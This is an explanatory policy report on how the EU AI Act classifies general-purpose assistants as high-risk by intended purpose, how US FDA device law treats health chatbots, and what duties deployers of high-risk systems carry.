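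Another company uses the same advertisements but adds a sentence to its terms of service forbidding use in hiring. If its website also shows a recruiter drawing up a shortlist, the exclusion clearly fails. The case is closer if the website never mentions recruiters. The company could argue that its marketing does not promote hiring, and under paragraph 12 a bare disclaimer fails only where the overall presentation provides for or promotes the excluded use. But the assistant would probably still be high-risk, because advertising it as "for everything" is inconsistent with excluding hiring in the terms.

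The remaining company excludes hiring in its terms, instructions, technical documents and marketing. Ranking candidates is then outside the intended purpose, and a recruiter who does it anyway is misusing the product. But hiring is only one of the uses listed in Annex III. If the company still presents the assistant as suitable for all other tasks, the assistant is high-risk by the same reasoning, because those tasks include scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. To leave the high-risk tier through exclusions, the company would have to exclude, in concrete terms, every listed use that its assistant could feasibly serve.

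Excluding "hiring" would also need careful wording, because a ban on every question about job applications would rule out many uses that are not high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs to a vacancy, which falls outside the recruitment category because the candidate controls it, not the employer. An assistant could therefore help an applicant rewrite a CV without entering the high-risk tier, but scoring the same CV for an employer falls under a listed use.

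### Who sets the purpose

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) gives two readings of how the Act treats products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. On one reading, users define the product's intended purpose by deciding what to use it for. On the other, the law presumes that a broadly marketed product has high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly excluded them.

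The best argument that the user sets the purpose is that often only the user knows it. A recruiter knows that forty CVs belong to real applicants, while the provider sees text that could equally come from a training exercise. The Act's wording also supports this view, because under Article 25 someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems not yet classified as high-risk, so lawmakers must have expected some of them to start outside that tier. If all of them started inside it, a company whose customers mostly want recipes and emails would have to prepare for exam scoring, credit checks and asylum decisions.

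This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". A recruiter cannot set the purpose under that definition without first becoming a provider through Article 25. A small employer might then be responsible for documenting a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

One reason to presume that the provider of a broad product intends high-risk uses is that it chooses to market the product broadly to sell more. DLA Piper notes that many companies explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and decisions in the public sector. A company that tells employers its assistant can do any office task implies that it can screen applicants. The provider is also better placed than the recruiter to test the assistant and fix its faults. Without some such presumption, a company that honestly advertised "software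 for recruiters" would have heavy duties, while a rival could sell the same abilities as "help with your work" and have almost none.

A serious drawback of the presumption is that one listed use can put the whole assistant in the high-risk tier, including trivial uses such as writing birthday poems. This brings back the problem of a single strict tier for every use. The drawback may be less severe in practice, because the European Commission says the intended purpose also matters when authorities assess compliance, so a provider might be able to concentrate its testing on the listed uses. It is unclear how that would work for an assistant with uses in several areas of Annex III, and the Commission has left guidance on the requirements themselves for later.

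The presumption is the more accurate reading of paragraph 12, but it still allows for users setting the purpose. A recruiter who uses the assistant for hiring may be changing its purpose if the provider has consistently excluded hiring; otherwise, hiring was already part of the purpose. The provider's description of its product therefore determines whether the provider or the recruiter is responsible, although the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

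### What an exclusion changes

Providers can shift duties onto their customers by changing how their own documents describe a system's purpose. The European Commission states that a system whose intended purpose includes none of the uses in Annex III "cannot be classified as high-risk" under that annex. It adds that the provider must assess the purpose before the system goes on the market, and that actual use is not necessary for a system to be high-risk.

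Paragraph 12 does not require the assistant to refuse the task. The company that excluded hiring everywhere could sell an assistant that still ranks forty CVs whenever a recruiter asks. The exclusion would not change the quality of the ranking or the applicants' risk of an unfair rejection. Its main effect would be that the legal duties might shift to the recruiter, who may never have read it.

This objection has two reasonable replies. First, a consistent exclusion limits the provider's marketing, because it can no longer advertise to recruiters or let its sales staff demonstrate how the model shortlists candidates. Second, some customers would notice the exclusion. A large employer's lawyers are likely to read the terms before the company buys, and might send it to a supplier of purpose-built hiring software that meets the high-risk requirements.

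These replies are stronger for large organisations than for a manager who already has an assistant open and needs a shortlist by Friday. People don't always use the product intended for their request. Users who had OpenAI's separate health space, for example, still held most of their health conversations outside it. The comparison is loose because that space was a convenience, not a legal exclusion, but it suggests that a label alone will not much change where people take their requests. An exclusion would protect applicants more reliably if the assistant also declined to rank them.

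Enforcement alone would not close this gap. National authorities can examine a provider's classification, demand corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. But a provider that meets every condition in paragraph 12 has classified its system correctly under the Commission's test, even if many recruiters ignore the exclusion.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

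A system with an intended purpose listed in Annex III can still leave the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions. All four conditions are based on the idea that the system should not materially influence a decision about a person. The provider does not have to separately assess how much harm the system could do, but the European Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

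| Condition | Example that can qualify | Example that does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's professional licence against an official register | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
| Improving completed human work | Polishing the style of a judge's decision without changing its content | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
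| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for inconsistencies | Evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

Small changes can move a product across these limits. In the Commission's example, a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool chooses the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job. It is also high-risk if an added function compares CVs with the description and recommends suitable candidates.

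The example suggests that a general chat assistant will rarely qualify for these exceptions. It can sort CVs into folders, which is a minor task, but it can also score them. Article 6(3) applies to tools that their providers have limited to a minor task, and an assistant sold for general use has no such limit. A company could build a separate tool on the same model that only sorts files, and that tool might qualify.

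The draft treats several tools as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone, even if each tool would qualify for an exception alone. The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that finds CVs, extracts the candidates' experience and emails a shortlist to a manager is doing recruitment, whichever component ranks the candidates.

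In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that because most agents have much the same internal design, an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. They classify a recruitment agent as high-risk, while a customer service agent mainly has transparency and data protection duties unless it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is sound advice for a recruitment agent, but it is hard to follow for a general agent that customers can connect to their own databases after buying it.

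### Profiling and human review

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. According to the European Commission, an AI system always meets the "automated" part of this definition, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it is meant to evaluate people.

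Choosing the five best candidates from forty CVs is almost certainly profiling, because the assistant has to judge how well each person would do the job. The recruiter's request would therefore fall outside the exemption in Article 6(3), even if someone described it as preparation for an interview. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement or prediction about them.

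According to the Commission, adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's risk tier, although companies often hope it will. The Commission gives two reasons. First, human involvement does not change what a system is for, so software for ranking applicants is still recruitment software when a person checks the ranking. Second, high-risk systems must already have human oversight, so providing it can hardly move a system out of that tier. A reviewer's role can help show that a task is only preparatory, but the provider must still prove that the task meets one of the conditions in Article 6(3).

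The Commission's hiring examples show why a human reviewer may make little difference. One tool ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it, but its scores are the main input to their decision, so it is high-risk under the Act. Another runs background checks and labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the files, but employers with many applicants may discard those labelled high risk before anyone opens them. If the assistant picks five candidates out of forty and the recruiter reads only those five CVs, the other thirty-five applicants get no human review.

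How much a ranking influences the decision depends partly on how the recruiter uses it. DLA Piper says that authorities may have to examine actual practice to judge "material influence", and that a tool marketed as support may determine the outcome in a complex workflow. But the provider must classify the tool before its first sale, without knowing whether recruiters will read all forty CVs or stop after five.

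## Intended use under US medical device law

Under the EU AI Act, the risk tier of a broadly sold assistant depends mainly on what its provider has written about it. US device law also starts with a product's purpose, but the FDA can consider evidence beyond the maker's description. A company that labels its chatbot "not for diagnosis" may still be selling a medical device if other evidence shows that the company intends people to diagnose themselves with it. US device law covers only health uses, so the FDA does not regulate an assistant that ranks job applicants, even if it causes serious harm.

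### How software becomes a device

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, quotes the legal definition of a device from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A product is a device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for the cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Products intended to affect the structure or functions of the body also qualify, unless they work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as drugs do.

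This definition does not depend on the technology. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised, quotes the line that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such" in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A general-purpose model that can discuss drug doses is therefore a device only if someone offers it for a medical purpose.

Under FDA regulations, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its label, which the agency infers from what the company says and does. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a May 2026 essay by two students for the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law centre, says the FDA can look beyond promotional material to evidence such as the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution, and the company's knowledge of how customers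 use it. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, a 2026 note by the law firm Hall Render, advises companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs as well as their claims about it.

Since 2021, FDA regulations have said that a company does not intend a new use of an authorised device solely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. The maker of a scalpel, for example, does not need a new authorisation each time it learns that surgeons use the blade for something else. The rule does not apply to a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised, but it shows that the agency distinguishes between knowing about a use and intending it.

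American law also applies to each software function separately. If only some of a product's functions are device functions, the FDA regulates those and may examine how the others affect them. The FDA does not regulate the birthday poem, even if the same assistant also calculates doses. This avoids the main drawback of the European Commission's draft test, under which one listed use can put a whole assistant in the high-risk tier. Separating the functions is harder in practice when the same model handles both requests in one conversation.

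Even a function that meets the definition of a device may face no requirements. The FDA has a policy of "enforcement discretion" for some low-risk software, meaning it could apply the device rules but chooses not to. The agency's 2025 briefing says it concentrates on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed.

### Exclusions for wellness and decision support

In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the device definition by adding section 520(o) to the Act. One exclusion covers software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to diseases or conditions. An app that suggests an evening walk qualifies unless it suggests the walk as a treatment for diabetes. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing.

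A separate exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
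4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Because of the third condition, no tool for patients can use this exclusion. A program that shows a doctor the recommended paracetamol dose, with the guideline and the calculation, may fall outside device law. If it shows the same dose to a parent, it can fall outside device law only on other grounds. The distinction makes sense because a doctor can check the answer and a parent often cannot, but it requires the software's maker to know whether the user is a doctor or a parent.

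The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance on decision support, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The revised wellness guidance allows some non-invasive wearables to estimate measurements such as blood pressure without becoming regulated devices, provided their makers intend them only for wellness.

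These changes matter more to makers of hospital software and smartwatches than to makers of chat assistants. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the guidance's criteria still include whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can review its reasoning. A language model can write a plausible explanation for any dose, but that explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the number. It is unclear how much such an explanation should count as a basis for independent review.

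### When a model gives device-like answers

Instructions in a prompt might keep a general-purpose model outside device law. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 prompts that told them to provide only the kind of decision support that is not a device. One version of the prompt used brief instructions, and another added many examples. The researchers then presented preventive care and emergency scenarios from several areas of medicine.

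Both models stayed within the limits on preventive care questions. In the emergencies, after the brief instructions, 100% of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like, because they gave specific directions for diagnosis or treatment. When the request came from a "desperate intern" (a junior doctor), 80% of GPT-4's responses were device-like after the brief instructions and 68% after the longer prompt with examples. For Llama 3 the figures were 36% and 76%, so adding examples did not reliably help.

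The advice was clinically appropriate. For instance, a model might tell a bystander to give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. If the model withheld this advice to avoid being a device, the person could die. An answer can meet the legal description "device-like" and still be what the patient needs.

The study has limited value as evidence about current products. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, the set of scenarios was small, and developers have since changed how their models respond to instructions and medical questions. The percentages could be much higher or lower today. The results do show that a model can produce device-like output in high-stakes situations even when a company sincerely instructs it not to. They don't prove that either model was legally a device, because that depends on its maker's intentions.

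### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate health space that offered help with test results, appointments and general wellness. In its announcement, OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". ChatGPT Health is a hard case because its name and features are about health, but OpenAI disclaims the purposes that would make it a medical device.

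The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues that the health version of ChatGPT is a device anyway. It reasons that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, and that people will predictably use the health version to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI does not design the product to prevent this, the essay argues, the lack of safeguards is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent. It concludes that the FDA should be obliged to act.

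Someone who thinks a general tool lacks the necessary intended use can reply that, by the essay's argument, search engines and medical encyclopaedias would also be medical devices. On this view, OpenAI offers help with understanding information, and the user decides to treat the result as a diagnosis. The essay also infers intent too quickly from a missing safeguard. A company may leave out a safeguard because it is difficult to build or would block useful answers, and OpenAI reports some safeguards.

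The reply is convincing for a chat assistant with no special health features, but weaker for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI built the connection to medical records and advertised what the assistant could do with them. A person who uploads abnormal blood results and asks what they mean is close to asking for a diagnosis, whatever the announcement calls it. The FDA could reasonably infer a medical purpose from these features and their promotion, without relying on the essay's broader claim about missing safeguards. But OpenAI has extended these features to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so regulating only the separate space would no longer be enough.

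The FDA has not taken this view so far. MedTech Dive, an industry news outlet, reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview. The people it interviewed from outside the device industry wanted that to change. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots even when their makers do not market them for health.

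### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each case under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions differed in details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

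ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two for some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, its advice often changed when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care.

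OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use of the product, in which people can ask follow-up questions, and that it keeps updating the model. A later paper, *Evaluation Format, Not Model Capability, Drives Triage Failure* (2026), gave this reply some support. It compared the exam-style format, in which a model had to choose one of four letters, with messages written as a patient might write them. Models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate with the patient-style messages. They sometimes recommended emergency care in their own words but chose the letter for less urgent care when limited to the four options.

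The later paper makes the 52% figure a less reliable estimate of what happens to real users. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it tested five other general models on only 17 scenarios, and the researchers wrote the patients' messages. The trial by Bean and colleagues found that real people got much worse results than the models achieved alone, so ordinary use could be more or less dangerous than exam results suggest. To settle this, researchers would need to follow people who bring their own symptoms to the product.

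These results don't affect whether ChatGPT Health is a device, because that depends on the purpose the product is sold for, not on how well it performs. They matter because device status would require OpenAI to provide safety evidence before selling the product. Without that status, independent researchers ran this test after launch.

### UpDoc and the number of authorised devices

UpDoc, a company whose AI follows up with patients between appointments, instead asked the FDA for clearance. Innolitics dates the clearance to 23 December 2025, although UpDoc did not announce it until June 2026. The product uses a language model to talk with patients about their medication, but a physician sets the dosing instructions. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning fixed rules that always produce the same result from the same information.

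If a patient reports a blood sugar reading, the model can interpret the sentence and explain the next step, but the protocol determines that step. The model could still get the spoken number wrong or explain the instruction badly. But it cannot set the dose, and a tester can check the protocol against every instruction the physician might enter. When a parent asks ChatGPT for a dose, one model interprets the question, chooses the dose and explains it, without a separate protocol.

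Statements about whether the FDA has ever authorised a generative AI device seem to conflict. In September, MedTech Dive quoted government spokesperson Grace Davis Jamison as writing that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet a generative AI-enabled device. MedTech Dive's August news brief on the FDA's plans said only that "most" authorised AI devices do not use generative AI. Innolitics presents UpDoc as proof that a function based on a language model can get clearance.

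The most likely explanation is a difference in definitions. A 2024 FDA document defined a "GenAI-enabled device" as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If the agency considers UpDoc's fixed protocol to be the source of its medical output, it can clear the product without counting it as GenAI-enabled. This explanation is not fully satisfying, because the conversation with the patient also looks integral to what UpDoc does, and the spokesperson did not discuss the case. Both sides can still agree that the FDA has cleared a product containing a language model, but not one in which the model itself decides on treatment.

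MedTech Dive lists several generative AI tools with breakthrough designation, which does not permit sale. The FDA has also admitted some generative AI tools to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Patients can therefore encounter such a tool in a government programme before the FDA has authorised it.

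### The FDA's two-axis grid

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes the paper as a way to get early input. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

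The paper proposes to assess the risk of each function on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how far the function directs or takes action. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation specialist's commentary, lists its four steps: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. It is close to the "cost of one error" in the worked example of the chat assistant.

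This table shows four health functions that one general-purpose model could perform. Three come from the FDA's paper. The fourth, the paracetamol dose, is an addition, placed by analogy with the paper's example of advice on adjusting insulin. The positions are approximate because the FDA gives no scoring method.

| Function | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output | Position on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
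| Estimating someone's risk of future heart disease | Informs without directing | Moderate | Fairly low |
| Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs an action | Limited | Low |
| Telling a parent how much paracetamol to give | Directs an action | Potentially severe | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor | Acts on its own | Moderate | High for activity, lower for consequences |

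The hydrocortisone and paracetamol examples show why the grid needs two axes. Both answers are "just information" that tells someone what to do, but a mistake about the paracetamol could do much more harm than one about the cream, which would probably mean a few more itchy days. The FDA makes a similar comparison between two autonomous functions, treating the prescription of antibiotics for strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The birthday poem is not on the grid because it is not a device function.

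The grid cannot rank every pair of functions. The paracetamol advice is riskier than the hydrocortisone advice because it is equally directive and its errors are worse. Prescribing the antibiotics is more autonomous than advising on paracetamol, but its errors may be less serious. The FDA would have to weight the two axes to decide which of these should face stricter duties, and it has not proposed any weights.

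Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, more autonomy means less oversight, which makes an error more likely to cause harm. This is reasonable but incomplete, because autonomy does not determine how often a model is wrong. An autonomous function that makes very few errors could be safer than advice that is often wrong and that patients cannot check.

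According to the paper, the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum. A chat assistant's answer can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. Arnold & Porter notes that a conversation can begin with general information and become more directive as it continues, so the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations. The agency may rate functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for professionals. It would count unnecessary emergency department visits as harm, as well as failures to send people who need to go.

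A parent's conversation about a feverish child could move across the grid in a few minutes. It might start with what causes fevers, turn to whether paracetamol is suitable, and end with a dose for the child's weight. Only the answers about the dose clearly direct a serious action, but the company has to prepare for them before the conversation begins.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation, partly modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. Medical schools cannot test a student on every future patient, so they test important abilities and then supervise the student's work. A device that accepts any question similarly cannot be tested on every question, and the FDA would test it in two stages before sale.

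The first stage, benchmarking, tests the device on many cases outside patient care. The paper proposes ten elements, and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics lists three for safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including whether the device asks necessary follow-up questions and calculates doses correctly from a patient's weight. Two check whether results remain reliable when users phrase questions differently or come from different groups, and the last is for agents that carry out several steps.

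The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks performance under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data
- letting it work alongside real care while hiding its output from the people providing that care, known as shadow deployment
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial

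Not every device would need a prospective study, which could leave a serious gap for products that patients use alone. Running a model on old records would have missed the difficulties that members of the public had in the trial by Bean and colleagues, though testing with actors might have revealed some of them.

The choice of comparison could also decide which devices pass. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The panel is the harder standard, since a group can correct one member's mistakes. A company could argue that even the median is too strict for a parent who can't reach a clinician at night. But the same device may also replace a doctor who is available, and it may be worse than that doctor even if it is better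 than no help.

The paper says the evaluation must cover "the final user-facing device" as the company intends to deploy it, not just the foundation model. A software company that builds a dosing tool on someone else's model would have to test the tool with its own instructions, interface and connections to patient records. Results for the underlying model could inform the review but would not replace testing the tool. The FDA suggests voluntary master files through which model developers could supply those results confidentially.

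This approach suits a dosing tool better than a general chat assistant, which has almost no limits on its scope. A tester can check whether the dosing tool refuses questions outside its scope and answers those within it, since the FDA would also count excessive refusals as a failure.

Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also points out that the paper does not explain how a company should set the design requirements that would determine the pass marks. For a tool with open-ended answers, setting those requirements may be harder than running the tests.

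The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a premarket study examines only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch problems that appear later. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper authorisations, but its point about changing software is sound. However, patients would bear more of the risk while the manufacturer gathers evidence. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

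### Device status and device classes

The grid applies only to functions that are already devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticises the agency for not explaining when a generative AI function becomes a device. For ChatGPT, this question must be settled first, because if its advice on paracetamol is not a device function, the FDA's assessment of how dangerous that advice could be has no legal effect.

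Covington also finds it unclear how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I, II and III, or how much testing each position would require. The grid measures potential harm, but a device's route to market also depends on whether a similar device already exists. A tool that only recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low on the grid, but it would start in Class III by default if no similar device existed. UpDoc's 510(k) clearance, by contrast, relied on a comparison with a product already on sale.

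In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on 19 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for keeping the two schemes separate. It supports using the axes to decide what evidence a company should collect, but opposes using them as a "de facto new classification system". It asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the grid, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples. Otherwise, companies could place similar products differently on the grid, and a small difference in description could lead to a large difference in duties.

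The Chamber's members include device makers and foundation model developers, who would benefit from lighter rules. Its concern about boundaries is still justified, since a company could rewrite "take 200 milligrams" as "parents often give 200 milligrams" to look less directive. More controversially, the Chamber does not want the FDA to presume that functions for patients are riskier. It argues that collecting information for a later appointment differs from recommending an immediate change in medication. This is true, but the parent at home usually has no later appointment where someone will check the answer.

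The Chamber's letter was one of more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Some lawyers raised a more basic objection, questioning the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a federal test of clinical competence could overlap with their role.

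Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA was still planning to develop its policy in early November. Formal rules could take months or years. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency developed its policy through decisions on individual products. It may do so again, starting with companies such as UpDoc that apply for clearance. If a company maintains that its chatbot is not a device, the FDA has no application from it to decide on.

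## What deployers owe and when they become providers

The organisation that uses an AI product often knows more about the stakes than the product's developer. If a recruiter ranks forty CVs with a chat assistant, the recruiter's employer can tell the applicants that the assistant was used and have someone read every CV. The developer can do neither. The AI Act gives the employer duties too, but most apply only if the system is high-risk. If the employer makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose, the Act treats the employer as a provider.

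### The duties of deployers

Suppose an employer buys software made for ranking job applicants. The software is high-risk, and the employer is its deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, the employer must:

- use the software according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it
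- make sure that the data it enters is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the software, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work
- tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them

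If the employer has reason to think the software could endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using the software and alert the provider and the authorities. A public authority must not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

An employer can do almost all of this without access to the model. It can train a reviewer, keep records and write to applicants. But the duty to follow instructions helps only if the instructions cover the employer's use, and those for a general chat assistant may not mention ranking applicants. The duty to tell people about decisions covers only systems listed in Annex III. If a hospital's dosing software is high-risk only because it is a medical device, Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell patients about it.

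Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must cover:

- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system
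- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer sends the results of its assessment to the national authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Article 27 covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure.

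The duty to do the assessment depends more on the type of organisation than on how serious an error would be. A town council that uses ranking software to hire one gardener must do it, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software to screen thousands of applicants does not have to. A public body may have stronger obligations to respect people's rights, but an unfair rejection by either employer can harm an applicant just as much.

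The European Union's 2026 amendment made the assessment easier to prepare. Under the new text, a deployer can include parts of an existing data protection assessment or refer to them. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, must also produce a questionnaire for deployers. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft.

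### When the duties start

Articles 25, 26 and 27 start to apply with the other delayed high-risk duties, in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. Until December 2027, an employer that ranks applicants with AI has none of these duties.

Some employers will still not have to comply with Article 26 in 2028. The exemption for systems already on the market covers "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers. An employer using hiring software covered by the exemption therefore doesn't have to comply until the software's design changes significantly. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities also applies to deployers.

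The duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies to every deployer. It could include warning recruiters about using a chat assistant to rank CVs, but employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Three ways to become a provider

Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

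1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Rebranding is the simplest way for a deployer to become a provider. A recruitment agency that buys ranking software and offers it to clients under its own name becomes the provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.

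Substantial modification is harder to judge. The Act defines it as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, June 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to make the retailer a provider.

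It is less clear whether smaller changes make the retailer a provider. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. Neither change involves new code or training data, but both could alter the risk to applicants. The retailer can at least compare each change with the original assessment. If that assessment covered a wide range of jobs and settings, the retailer can change more without becoming a provider.

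A change of purpose matters most for general-purpose models because it can happen without any technical change. It is also the hardest of the three to identify. CERRE points out that a general-purpose system usually has no original conformity assessment that fixes its purpose, so there is no agreed baseline for deciding whether the purpose has changed.

An employer that changes a system's purpose becomes a provider only if the system was not already high-risk. An employer that uses an assistant to rank CVs therefore remains a deployer if the assistant's broad marketing had already made it high-risk, but can become a provider if the assistant's provider had excluded all high-risk uses.

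### How the two sets of duties compare

A provider must make the system safe enough to sell, and a deployer must use it properly. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces some of the provider duties from Article 16, including the formal steps before a sale. The table compares the main duties for an Annex III system such as hiring software.

| Subject | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
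| Instructions | Follows them | Writes them |
| Human oversight | Assigns competent people | Designs the system so that people can oversee it |
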